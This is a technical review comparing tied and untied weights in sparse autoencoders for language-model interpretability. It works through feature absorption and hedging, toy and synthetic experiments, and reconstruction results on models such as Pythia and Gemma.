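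Rangamani and colleagues also show that the expected gradient of the reconstruction error becomes very small near the true directions as the number of latents grows. This is consistent with a minimum there but doesn't prove one, and they rely on simulations for the rest. Nguyen, Wong and Hegde (2018) prove in *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models* that gradient descent on a tied autoencoder moves to within a small distance of the true directions if it starts close enough and has unlimited data. For ReLU latents with positive strengths, their proof requires negative biases and a tight limit on the number of active features, which they suspect may come from their method of analysis.

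These results don't conflict with the theorem by O'Neill and colleagues, because they apply near the true solution and to particular input distributions, while the theorem concerns every sparse input. They are also weak evidence for tying over untying, because they cover the range where the choice matters least. At an overlap of 0.1, for example, the cancelling row e₁ has a cosine of 0.995 with d₁, the row a tied encoder would use.

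Two theories from 2025 also assume tied weights. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse an SAE without biases or an L1 penalty, and assume that no two features overlap positively. They prove that, as inputs approach having only one active feature each, the transpose of the feature matrix minimises the reconstruction error and recovers every feature. If the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features, this solution is unique up to the order of the latents.

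When several features are active, a tied encoder can shrink their values or set them to zero. In one example, three directions 120 degrees apart have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the tied encoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Part of that loss is unavoidable. The directions sum to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every strength leaves the activation unchanged, and no encoder could distinguish the original strengths from 0.4, 0.2 and 0. But the tied encoder doesn't return this sparser answer either.

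Cui and colleagues also state a theorem that, for any SAE with at least as many latents as features, the transpose still minimises reconstruction error in such polygon arrangements without extreme sparsity. The three directions are a counterexample once the SAE has a fourth latent. A tied SAE with rows (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) reconstructs every point in the plane exactly, because the ReLU keeps whichever row of each opposite pair has a positive dot product with the point. The transpose leaves an error of 0.25 on d₁ + d₂. The four-latent SAE therefore has lower reconstruction error, even though none of its rows has to match a feature.

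*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) ties the encoder and decoder directions but gives each latent its own output scale. Its training method adjusts each latent's bias to control how often the latent fires, and the paper proves that a version of this method recovers all the features under its model of the data. In the example with cosine 0.6, a bias of −0.6 reduces the true latent from 1 to 0.4. An output scale of 2.5 would restore it to 1, so d₁ and d₂ would each be reconstructed exactly. But on d₁ + d₂, both latents are already at the correct value of 1 after the bias, and the same scale would raise them to 2.5. A free scale can undo shrinkage on one kind of input, but it cannot subtract another feature's contribution. Neither theory includes a free encoder, so neither shows that tying helps recovery.

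### The 2023 debate about expressive power

In the discussion of Huben's October 2023 post, a reader asked whether untied weights were good because they were more expressive, or bad because they might encourage the SAE to exploit nonlinearity. On the second concern, untying adds no nonlinearity in this design. The tied and untied encoders each have one ReLU in the same place and differ only in the linear map before it.

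Ewart made a similar point against the argument that tied latents read features the way an MLP layer does. He noted that separate weights allow a simple linear computation, in which a latent takes the dot product along its own direction and subtracts the dot product along another feature's direction. He suggested that this could remove noise when the two features have overlapping directions but never occur together.

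His condition that the features never occur together is necessary only when the encoder row uses the plain difference d₁ − d₂. If the cosine between the two directions is 0.6, the row (d₁ − d₂)/0.4 gives 1 for d₁ and a negative number for d₂, but zero for d₁ + d₂. The row e₁, which subtracts only 0.6d₂ from d₁ before scaling, works for all three inputs. It is also shorter, with a length of 1.25 instead of 2.24, so it amplifies noise less.

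Huben defended the expressive power of tied weights by pointing out that, ignoring the biases and the ReLU, a tied autoencoder reconstructs perfectly if WᵀW = I, which many matrices satisfy. This condition ensures reconstruction, but reading each feature separately requires W_eW_d = I, with the product in the other order. If the rows of W have length 1, WᵀW = I is also possible only when m = n, since the diagonal entries of WᵀW sum to m and those of I sum to n. In larger SAEs, the ReLU has to turn off enough latents to compensate, as in the four-latent SAE above.

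In the two-direction example, a tied SAE can satisfy Huben's condition with perpendicular rows, such as d₁ and u = (d₂ − 0.6 d₁)/0.8. It then reconstructs d₁, d₂ and d₁ + d₂ exactly, but d₂ alone turns on both latents, at 0.6 and 0.8, and neither latent represents the second feature. Besides leaving interference in the latent values, tying can make the training loss lower for these wrong directions than for the true ones. With an L1 coefficient of 0.1, the total loss over the three inputs is 0.48 for the perpendicular rows. A tied SAE that uses the true directions, with the same bias on both latents, cannot get below about 0.73, while an untied SAE with the true decoder columns reaches 0.40.

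*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) ties the weights so that each latent corresponds to one direction, accepting that reconstruction may be worse. It suggests that tying can also prevent feature absorption.

Ewart did not think expressive power should be the goal in itself. He said that Anthropic had found dictionaries from FISTA, a faster relative of ISTA, less useful than SAEs even though they reconstructed better at the same sparsity. He thought the link between sparse latents and interpretable ones might not hold for more expressive encoders, but said this needed rigorous testing. Bricken and colleagues reported that standard dictionary learning methods had overfitted. They also worried about finding features that the language model cannot access, because exact sparse recovery is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general) and the model cannot be doing it.

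This worry gives little reason to prefer tied weights. An untied latent computes ReLU(w·x + b), the same form as a single ReLU neuron that takes the same activation as input. Such a neuron could therefore detect any signal the latent detects, though the network may not contain one that does. An encoder with many steps or a hidden layer is different, because the network may need several layers to compute the same function. O'Neill and colleagues reply that ruling out such encoders is still too restrictive, since the activations come from many rounds of attention and MLP computation.

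They tested stronger encoders on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, with 16,896 latents in each dictionary. GPT-4o wrote explanations for 500 latents from each method, and a second instance used the explanations to predict which new text examples would activate each latent. The median F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.6 for the ordinary SAE and 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer. An iterative sparse coding method also scored about 0.6, though they had not tuned it well. Evidently, a more expressive encoder does not have to make latents less interpretable. However, the scores measure how well GPT-4o could predict when latents activate, and a predictable latent may still represent something that GPT-2 never uses.

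## Synthetic data: when tying recovers the true features and when it fails

Researchers cannot check an SAE's latents against the true features of a language model, because nobody has a list of those features. In synthetic data, researchers choose the feature directions and firing rates themselves, so they can check whether the SAE recovers them. Most synthetic work on tied weights has studied features that occur together, and particularly a failure called feature absorption.

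### How absorption lowers the loss

Features often form hierarchies. The word "short" starts with S, so a feature for the first letter should be active whenever a feature for the word is. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. One latent seemed to detect tokens starting with S but stayed off on "short". A latent for "short" fired instead. It had absorbed the more general feature, in that its decoder column contained some of the "starts with S" direction. After the researchers removed that direction from the "short" latent, ablating the latent no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter.

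Absorption is hard to notice because the examples on which a latent fires don't include the ones where it should have fired but didn't. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs.

Two features are enough to show why training produces it. Let p (the parent) and c (the child) be perpendicular directions of length 1, and let c occur only together with p. The SAE then receives either p or p + c, apart from inputs where both are absent. A faithful SAE uses p and c as its encoder rows and as its decoder columns. An untied SAE can use these instead:

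$$e_1 = p - c, \quad e_2 = \sqrt{2}\,c, \qquad d_1 = p, \quad d_2 = \frac{p+c}{\sqrt{2}}$$

On p + c, the first latent receives 1 − 1 = 0 and stays off. The second outputs √2, and √2 times its decoder column is exactly p + c. The table compares this solution with the faithful one and with a tied SAE that has the same decoder columns and no bias.

| SAE | Input | Latent values | Squared error | L1 cost |
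|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | p | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Faithful | p + c | 1 and 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Absorbing, untied | p | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Absorbing, untied | p + c | 0 and 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Absorbing, tied | p | 1 and 0.71 | 0.5 | 1.71 |
| Absorbing, tied | p + c | 1 and 1.41 | 1 | 2.41 |

The untied SAE reconstructs both inputs perfectly, and its L1 norm is 1.41 instead of 2 when both features are present. The tied SAE cannot switch off its first latent on p + c, because that latent's encoder row is p, so it outputs 2p + c. It also fires its second latent on p alone. A bias of −0.71 on the second latent would remove the error on p but leave an error of 0.5 on p + c, where the L1 norm would be only 0.29 lower than with the faithful solution. This would give a lower total loss than the faithful solution only if the L1 coefficient were above about 1.7.

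*A is for Absorption* proves that the untied SAE can also get there gradually. With encoder rows p − δc and c and decoder columns p and c + δp, reconstruction is perfect for every δ between 0 and 1, and the L1 cost on p + c is 2 − δ. Part of that saving comes from the second decoder column, which grows longer as δ rises. If the columns must keep length 1, the cost is

$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

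which still falls all the way from 2 to 1.41. So even the smallest step from the faithful solution towards absorption lowers the loss.

A tied SAE has no such path, but a wrong solution can still have a lower L1 penalty when features are hierarchical. Suppose its two rows are (p + c)/√2 and (p − c)/√2, which are perpendicular. Without any bias, they reconstruct both p and p + c exactly, with an L1 penalty of 1.41 for each input. If the child is present on a share s of the parent's inputs, an SAE with rows p and c has an average penalty of 1 + s on those inputs. The rotated SAE therefore has the lower penalty once s exceeds 0.41, although neither of its latents matches a feature. Small rotations away from the true directions still raise the loss when the L1 coefficient is small, so a tied SAE that gets close to those directions during training will probably stay there.

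### The toy experiments of October 2024

David Chanin's October 2024 post *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* tested tying on data of this kind. The data had four perpendicular features, each with strength 1, in 50 dimensions. Feature 0 fired on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. The SAEs had four latents, one for each feature, and were trained on 100 million activations with an L1 penalty.

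When all four features fired independently, an untied SAE recovered them perfectly. Chanin then let feature 1 fire only when feature 0 did, keeping feature 1's overall rate at 5%. The untied SAE now showed feature absorption. When both features were present, the latent for feature 0 was off and the latent for feature 1 fired at 1.42, almost exactly the √2 from the derivation. The post also varied the data and the penalty.

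| Data (parent p, child c) | p alone: parent and child latents | Both: parent and child latents | c alone: parent and child latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| c only with p | 0.99 and 0 | 0 and 1.42 | does not occur |
| Same, but p's strength varies (standard deviation 0.1) | 1.14 and 0 | 0.20 and 1.37 | does not occur |
| c with p 95% of the time, L1 coefficient 0.005 | 1.00 and 0 | 0.61 and 1.07 | 0 and 0.93 |
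| Same, L1 coefficient 0.02 | 0.98 and 0 | 0 and 1.40 | 0 and 0.70 |

In the second row, the parent's latent fires weakly when both features are present. The child's latent adds p and c in a fixed proportion, so it can't reproduce changes in p's strength, and the parent's latent corrects for this. When p's strength fell to 0.75, the parent's latent didn't fire at all. Chanin calls this pattern partial absorption. The last two rows show that absorption can occur without a perfect hierarchy and gets worse as the sparsity penalty rises.

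The post has no explanation for why the child latent's encoder row also picked up some of p in the last case. The p component may be there because it reduces the error on c alone. With the row √2 c, the latent would fire at 1.41 on c alone and reconstruct p + c, for a squared error of 1. The row √2 c + 0.71p with a bias of −0.71 still gives 0 on p and 1.41 on p + c, but it gives 0.71 on c alone, which halves the error.

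With tied weights, the SAE learned the four true directions without absorption. Chanin then tried superposition, with ten features in nine dimensions and cosines of about ±0.1 between them. Feature 0 again fired on 25% of inputs and the others on 5%, with feature 1 firing only when feature 0 did. The untied SAE still showed absorption, while the tied SAE recovered all ten directions. The tied SAE's reconstruction error was no longer zero, as expected, since its encoder cannot cancel the interference between overlapping features.

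Both data sets behind these results favour tying. The child was present on 20% of the parent's inputs, well below the 41% at which the rotated solution starts to give a tied SAE a lower loss. A cosine of 0.1 is also too small for a separate encoder to help much.

In the comments, Chanin asked whether anyone knew of data on which an untied SAE finds the correct features and a tied one doesn't. A reader had no specific example but thought small toy models are often too symmetric and too simple for untied weights to help, so tying can fix many problems there. The earlier pair of features with cosine 0.6 is a candidate because the true directions don't minimize a tied SAE's loss, but that calculation doesn't show what a trained SAE would learn.

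### Whether the extra sparsity is a gain

Another reader of the post agreed that untied weights are a hack, but objected that tying them greatly reduces sparsity on real problems. They found the features of untied SAEs mostly interpretable and useful, and wondered whether tied and untied encoders might both be the wrong way to infer sparse features. Chanin replied that sparsity is not worth having if it comes from absorption, which makes latents less interpretable. A language model may well represent some features that are active very often, such as whether a token is a noun. He thinks an SAE should recover those features as they are, and that sparsity is only a proxy for that goal.

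The derivation supports Chanin on absorption. The input p + c should activate two latents, but the absorbing SAE activates only one and has the same reconstruction error. Ranking SAEs by sparsity at equal error therefore favors the absorbing SAE over the correct one.

However, a separate encoder also makes latents sparser when it cancels interference, as in the cosine-0.6 example, where the latent it switches off should be off. L0 falls by one whether the encoder stops a latent from firing when its feature is absent or, through absorption, when its feature is present, so L0 can't be used to distinguish the two. The disagreement is about which of them accounts for most of the sparsity gained by untying on language models. Chanin's toy data can't be used to settle this, because its features barely overlap and absorption is therefore almost the only way untying can increase sparsity.

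Other commenters suggested keeping the untied encoder and checking the trained SAE for signs of absorption, for example by comparing the inputs that score highest along a latent's encoder row with those that score highest along its decoder column. One argued that absorption is only dangerous if it goes unnoticed. Leaving the encoder untied would keep the sparsity, but the researcher would have to correct for every absorbed feature afterwards.

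### Tying fails when latents run short

Chanin had said that the true test would be to train tied SAEs on real language models. In a follow-up post, *Broken Latents* (December 2024), Chanin and Till trained tied SAEs on Gemma 2 2B using JumpReLU, a version of ReLU that also sets positive values below a threshold to zero. The SAEs still seemed to show absorption or something like it, which is evidence against tying being a complete cure. The test doesn't rule out that tying reduced the problem, because the post gives no figures for it and no matched untied SAE for comparison.

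To find out what had gone wrong, the post returns to toy data and changes the number of latents. Tying still worked when there were more latents than features. The data had four perpendicular features, each firing independently on 20% of inputs, and the SAEs had eight latents. The tied SAE learned each feature once, and its other four latents died. In the untied SAE, only two latents died. It learned one feature twice and used another latent for features 0 and 1 together, which fired in place of their separate latents whenever both features were present. An untied SAE with spare latents can evidently learn combinations even of unrelated features. When feature 0 became the parent of features 1 and 2, the tied SAE again recovered every feature.

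With fewer latents than features, tying failed when some features fired together. Chanin and Till used 20 perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and gave the SAEs five latents. Ignoring a feature adds an expected error equal to its firing probability times its squared strength, and this error was highest for features 4 to 8. When all features fired independently, the tied and untied SAEs both learned exactly those five. Chanin and Till then made feature 12 fire whenever feature 5 or 7 did. Feature 12 had no latent of its own, and the tied SAE mixed some of it into the latents for features 5 and 7. Each of these two latents also included a negative amount of the other's feature.

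The mixing is easiest to follow with a single latent. Take p and c as before and suppose that the SAE has no biases and only one latent, with direction w, which it uses for both encoding and decoding. If w = p, the latent reconstructs p perfectly and leaves an error of 1 on p + c, because it ignores c. Now tilt w towards c by an angle θ. The error on p becomes sin²θ, and the error on p + c becomes 1 − sin 2θ. If the child is present on a share s of the parent's inputs, the average error on those inputs is

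$$(1-s)\sin^2\theta + s\,(1-\sin 2\theta)$$

For small angles, the harm done on p grows with the square of θ, while the saving on p + c grows in proportion to θ. A small tilt is therefore always worthwhile, and the best one satisfies

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2s}{1-s}$$

For s = 0.25, the best angle is 17 degrees, and the average error falls from 0.25 to 0.17. At that angle, the latent represents neither p nor p + c.

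Untying doesn't help when an SAE has only one latent. For a decoder column d of length 1, the latent value that minimizes squared error on an input x is d·x, which is what a tied encoder computes. A separate encoder can improve reconstruction only when several decoder columns overlap. *Broken Latents* confirms this with single-latent SAEs trained on a parent feature with two child features. The tied and untied SAEs learned nearly identical mixtures of all three features.

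The negative amounts in the five-latent experiment have a similar explanation. If the latents for features 5 and 7 both contain an amount α of feature 12, their dot product is α², and the decoder adds too much of feature 12 when features 5 and 7 fire together. If each latent also contains −α²/2 of the other's feature, the dot product returns to zero. The trained latents were perpendicular. A tied SAE can only reduce interference between its latents by making them perpendicular, and the post suggests that this bias is why tied SAEs resist absorption. In this experiment the latents were perpendicular but did not match the true features, so an extra penalty on overlapping latents would have had no effect.

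Making the parent more important did not help either. When the parent was feature 6, the one with the highest expected error, two of the tied SAE's latents represented mixtures of features 5, 6 and 7, and the remaining latent represented feature 3. With 20 features in 19 dimensions, the tied SAE learned a noisier version of the same mixtures.

Chanin and Till noticed that histograms of the mixed latents' values had several peaks, because these latents fired strongly on their main feature and weakly when feature 12 occurred alone. They added a penalty on weak firings, and the tied SAE then learned the correct five features. In the harder case, where feature 6 was the parent, the penalty gave clean latents, but none of them represented feature 6. They struggled to make the method work on language models, where they suspect the peaks overlap too much.

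The tied SAEs in the post also have no encoder bias, only a shared bias, so they differ from the untied SAEs in two ways. This probably matters little for these results, because neither the absorbing solution nor the single-latent calculation requires a bias.

### Feature hedging

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this second kind of mixing "hedging". An SAE hedges when it has too few latents to represent two correlated features separately and reduces its error by putting a little of one feature into the latent for the other.

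They trained single-latent SAEs on two perpendicular features. When the second feature fired only with the first, on 20% of the first one's inputs, the latent's cosine with the second feature was about a quarter of its cosine with the first, for both the encoder row and the decoder column. The formula above gives a ratio of 0.24 for s = 0.2.

Even without a strict hierarchy, the latent also picked up some of the second feature when that feature fired more often with the first (20% of the time) than without it (10%), although a strong L1 penalty prevented this. When the second feature fired less often with the first than without it, the latent picked up a negative amount of it, and a stronger penalty made no difference. In both cases, an SAE with two latents recovered the two features exactly.

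For direct evidence on tied SAEs, *Feature Hedging* calculates the loss for a single tied latent at different mixtures of the parent and child features. The loss was lowest at a mixture of the two, both when the parent usually fired alone (s = 0.25) and when it usually fired with the child (s = 0.75). An L1 coefficient of 0.1 did not move the minimum. The paper doesn't train tied and untied SAEs side by side, but tying can't prevent hedging because hedging changes the encoder and decoder in the same way.

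| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | sparsity penalty | reconstruction error |
| Latents available | one for the parent and one for the child | one for the two features together |
| Encoder and decoder | change differently | change together |
| Making the SAE wider | makes it worse | makes it better |
| Tying the weights | removed it in toy models with enough latents | makes little or no difference |

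Hedging also appears in SAEs trained on language models. The team added 64 new latents to trained SAEs, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder columns moved along the new latents' decoder directions, compared with random directions. If an old latent had been hedging, its decoder column should lose the component that a new latent can now represent. On Gemma 2 2B, the movement was much larger in narrow SAEs, but it exceeded the random level even at the largest width, 65,536 latents. The encoder and decoder were tied only at initialisation, so the measurement concerns untied weights.

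Adding latents to an untied SAE therefore reduces hedging but increases absorption. A tied SAE might avoid this trade-off if tying still prevented absorption at large widths, since the designer could then add latents to reduce hedging. The toy results with eight latents for four features suggest that this is possible. Chanin and Till doubt that language-model SAEs are ever that wide, since the features almost certainly outnumber the latents.

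### Larger benchmarks, and the limits of synthetic data

More realistic synthetic data became available in 2026, but it has not yet been used to test tying directly. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates activations from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 features active on average. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, and features also fire in correlated groups. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, so hedging should be common. The paper compares five SAE designs, none of which is a one-layer SAE with tied weights. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trains 35 SAEs of the same five designs on this data.

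One of the five, the Matching Pursuit SAE, comes close to tying because it has no encoder matrix. It picks the latent whose decoder column has the largest dot product with the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what is left. Each step uses the same vector to detect a feature and to reconstruct it, but the repetition makes the method more powerful than a one-layer encoder. It had the best reconstruction of the five designs but matched the true features poorly. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved while its match with the true features got worse. They conclude that it exploits the overlaps between features. Using the same directions for detection and reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that they match the true features, although this is only weak evidence about a tied encoder that makes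 a single pass.

Matryoshka SAEs, which are also trained to reconstruct the activation from smaller subsets of their latents, matched the true features best. This training makes absorption harder, because a general latent with exceptions would worsen the reconstruction from a small subset. It does this with an untied encoder, but increases hedging in the small subsets. As detectors of individual features, the latents reached an average F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for classifiers trained on the correct answers. A linear readout of the activations can evidently detect most of these features, but SAE training doesn't find it.

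Separate encoder and decoder weights don't guarantee recovery either, even when there are enough latents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents. Three common designs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one of the two versions of the data. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 19 other features of equal strength produce interference of about 0.44, close to half the signal. Cui and colleagues likewise found in simulations that SAEs generally miss some features unless very few are active at once. A separate encoder should matter most when interference is this strong, so a tied SAE on the same data would have been a useful comparison.

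Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound. If a design fails on data built from linear features, the structure SAEs are designed to recover, there is little reason to expect it to work on a language model. Success is weaker evidence, because a language model's activations may have structure that the synthetic data lacks. Some features may not be single directions, and nobody knows how many features to simulate or how they should overlap and form hierarchies.

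Whether the true directions give a tied SAE its lowest loss depends on how often a child feature accompanies its parent, how many features share each latent, and how much related features overlap. In the October 2024 experiments, the child accompanied its parent 20% of the time, and both posts kept the overlaps at about 0.1 or less. When features occurred together, tying alone recovered them only if there were at least as many latents as features. The "short" example suggests that real activations do contain hierarchies, but we can't determine any of these three quantities from it.

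## Comparisons on language models: reconstruction and interpretability

Researchers have to compare SAEs on language models indirectly, by measuring how well each SAE reconstructs the activations, how many latents still fire after training, and how easily a person or another language model can explain those latents. Tying could help on one measure and hurt on another. Few papers compare tied and untied SAEs on a language model, and none seems to report all three measures for the same pair.

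### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The tied and untied SAEs should have the same number of latents and the same biases, and should train on the same activations for the same number of steps. It is also reasonable to match memory instead of width, which would let the tied SAE have almost twice as many latents.

Both SAEs also need the same treatment for dead latents. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) shows how much this can affect a result, though for a different pair of encoders: the standard one and one that scores latents by cosine similarity instead of the dot product. The main experiments used an auxiliary loss, which trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. With this loss, at least 99% of latents stayed alive with either encoder, and the explained variance differed by no more than 0.4%. Without it, on Gemma 2 2B, the standard encoder left 54% to 69% of its latents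 dead, while the cosine encoder left almost none. A countermeasure against dead latents could also hide a difference between tied and untied SAEs, so the most informative test would run both designs with and without it.

To compare tied and untied SAEs, researchers need to train each design at several levels of sparsity, because an SAE can usually reconstruct better by letting more latents fire. If an untied SAE has an error of 0.28 with 60 active latents and a tied one has an error of 0.30 with 40, neither is clearly better. Researchers can then plot error against L0 for each design and check whether one curve lies below the other.

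Even a lower curve could come from absorption, so interpretability needs a separate measure. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the interpretability score in SAEBench, a public set of SAE tests. A language model uses a written explanation of a latent to predict when the latent will fire, as in the test by O'Neill and colleagues, and the score is the share of correct predictions. Sparser latents tend to be easier to explain but reconstruct worse, so *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) plots interpretability scores against reconstruction error instead of comparing single values.

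### What the early papers tested

Cunningham and colleagues tied the weights in all their main experiments, which used the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They say in a footnote that tying reduced performance somewhat on MLP data but not on residual-stream data. They don't specify the performance measure or give a table of tied and untied scores.

Their published comparisons are between tied latents and other kinds of directions, such as single neurons, random directions and principal components. The tied latents were more interpretable, especially in early layers, but this doesn't tell us how they compare with untied latents. Replacing the layer 2 residual stream of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) from 25 to 40. Without an untied SAE on the same layer, we can't tell how much of that increase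 came from tying.

Bricken and colleagues trained untied SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents and say they observed that untying adds capacity, but they give no scores for a tied SAE and acknowledge that they did no rigorous ablations.

Huben's *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* shows why comparing the two projects can't replace the missing experiment on tied and untied weights. The teams trained their SAEs at different sites in different language models, and they handled biases and dead latents differently. Anthropic also used about 800 times as many training tokens, and Bricken and colleagues found that more data made their latents subjectively sharper and more interpretable. The interpretability scores aren't comparable either, because one team scored its latents with GPT-3.5 and the other with Claude 2.

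No paper from 2024 seems to have isolated the effect of tying in ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. Two ablations from that year are easy to mistake for such a test. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) has an ablation called "untied encoders", which gives separate weights to the two computations inside a gated encoder. This made performance slightly worse, but the decoder had its own matrix in both versions, so the ablation did not test encoder-decoder tying. Gao and colleagues tested tied initialisation, which sets only the starting weights. Chanin and Till trained fully tied SAEs on Gemma 2 2B that year, but had no matched untied SAE for comparison.

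### Reconstruction: a modest cost from tying

The clearest published numbers come from *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026). The paper is mainly about saving memory by restricting each decoder column to a few coordinates of the activation, with the encoder tied to the decoder. Its baselines include an ordinary tied SAE, without the restriction on columns, and an ordinary untied SAE.

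Both baselines used the residual stream at layer 3 of Pythia-70M, which has 512 dimensions. Each SAE had 4,096 latents and a TopK activation that kept 64 of them for each input. The SAEs used the same optimiser, number of training steps and procedure for resetting dead latents. The results are averages over three random seeds.

| | Tied | Untied |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error | 0.388 | 0.342 |
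| Language-model loss recovered | 93.7% | 94.7% |
| Dead latents | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Storage | 8,210 KiB | 16,402 KiB |

Relative reconstruction error is the length of the error vector divided by the length of the activation. It was 0.046 (13%) higher with tied weights than with untied weights. The standard errors across seeds were 0.008 or less, so this difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

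To measure the loss recovered, Mendoza-Smith replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstructions and ran the rest of the language model. A score of 100% means that the model predicts text as well as with the original activations, and 0% means that it does no better than with all the activations set to zero. The difference of one percentage point is larger than it looks. Setting the activations to zero raises the prediction loss from 3.44 to 12.73, so one percentage point is about 0.09 of loss. The loss is about 4.03 with the tied SAE and 3.93 with the untied one, so the model's perplexity is about 10% higher with the tied SAE.

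Each SAE was trained on only 200,000 different tokens, about six times each, while Cunningham and colleagues used 5 to 50 million activations. A small training set usually favours the model with fewer parameters, here the tied one, but the untied SAE did better on new tokens. Overfitting is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

Short training could still have distorted the gap between tied and untied SAEs. In the same paper, an untied SAE with 16,384 latents on layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B had an error of 0.591, while one with 816 latents had an error of 0.488. The wider SAE could have copied the narrower one and kept its other latents off, so training evidently didn't find its best weights. Mendoza-Smith suggests that the activations at this layer occupy fewer dimensions than at layer 12, but too little training would also explain the result. The gap might therefore grow or shrink with more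 data.

The TopK activation helps this comparison by giving both SAEs exactly the same L0, but it makes the result harder to apply to ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. Under TopK, interference switches on a false latent only if it lifts that latent into the top 64, and no penalty shrinks the latents that stay on. On the other hand, 64 active latents is a lot for 512 dimensions. If they have equal strengths and overlap by 0.041, the lowest typical value for this width, the interference on each latent is about a third of the signal. A separate encoder then has a lot of interference to cancel, and the gap between the two SAEs could be smaller if they were sparser.

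Untying the weights also removes only part of the error caused by the encoder. Mendoza-Smith kept the untied SAE's decoder fixed and replaced its encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time and recalculates the values of all chosen latents after each pick. With the same 64 latents per input, the error fell from 0.343 to 0.270 in the run tested, a larger improvement than untying the weights gave. This fits the finding by O'Neill and colleagues that a one-layer encoder falls well short of a good sparse code even when its weights are untied.

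The paper also reports the opposite result on layer 5 of Pythia-70M, where the untied SAE had an error of 0.607, compared with 0.341 to 0.433 for the tied SAEs with restricted decoder columns. However, replacing the layer's activations with the untied reconstructions harmed the language model more than replacing them with zeros, and the best tied SAE recovered less than 4% of the loss. Training on this layer seems to have failed for every design, so the result is weak evidence about tying.

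A method that is looser than tying suggests where the cost on layer 3 comes from. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, let the encoder row differ from the decoder column but require their dot product to be 1. A tied SAE with directions of length 1 already satisfies this rule, so the method adds only one freedom, which is that the encoder row can have a part perpendicular to its decoder column. In the earlier example of two features with cosine 0.6, the cancelling row is

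$$e_1 = d_1 + p, \qquad p \cdot d_1 = 0, \qquad \lVert p \rVert = 0.75$$

Only the perpendicular part p cancels interference. On layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Brzozowski and Chung found that SAEs trained with a fixed strength for how each latent reads its own direction reconstructed better than standard untied ones at matched L0. Fixing this strength therefore doesn't seem to harm reconstruction, so the harm from tying probably comes from losing p, as the theory of interference predicts. This evidence is indirect because the comparison was with untied SAEs, not tied ones.

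Mendoza-Smith found a disadvantage to tying the weights on the residual stream, where Cunningham and colleagues had reported none. The results may be compatible, because an informal check could easily miss a difference as small as the one on layer 3. Mendoza-Smith's evidence is stronger because it comes from repeated runs with published scores, though it covers only one layer of one small model.

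Work outside language provides little evidence. *SAE-RNA* (2025), which applies SAEs to a language model for RNA sequences, uses untied weights but reports no comparison with tied ones. In image recognition, *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (2014) reports that tying improved generalisation in fully connected sparse autoencoders but worsened it in convolutional ones, which reuse the same small filters across an image. It suggests that the convolutional models' sparsity rule already restricted them heavily, and that tying restricted them too much. The paper shows no data for either result, but its explanation is a reason not to assume that tying has the same effect under every sparsity rule.

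### Surviving latents: conflicting results

Cunningham and colleagues had little trouble with dead latents on the residual stream. With suitable settings, they could train at least four times as many latents as dimensions before any died. They counted a latent as active if it fired more than 10 times across 10 million activations.

MLP layers, except the early ones, were much harder. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half the latents might fire often enough to be scored, which leaves fewer usable latents than neurons. Many latents died even with the L1 coefficient set to zero, so the sparsity penalty can't be the only cause. Cunningham and colleagues attribute the dead latents to the nonlinearity inside the MLP. It leaves a large part of the activation space unused, and a latent whose direction points into that part hardly ever fires, so it gets stuck there.

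They found that separate encoder and decoder matrices kept more latents alive on MLP data, but they don't explain why or say how many more. A latent that never fires gets no gradient in either version, so the separate matrices must have prevented latents from dying rather than revived dead ones. The missing decoder bias may have contributed, because an untied SAE can make up for it with one constant latent and a tied SAE can't. If it did, adding a shared bias to both versions should shrink the difference.

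On the residual stream, Mendoza-Smith's baselines differ in the opposite direction, but their dead-latent rates of 0.3% and 0.6% amount to only about 12 and 25 of 4,096 latents. Both SAEs had their dead latents reset during training, which could hide a larger difference. The test also used only 5,000 tokens, so a latent that fires on one token in 10,000 would probably count as dead.

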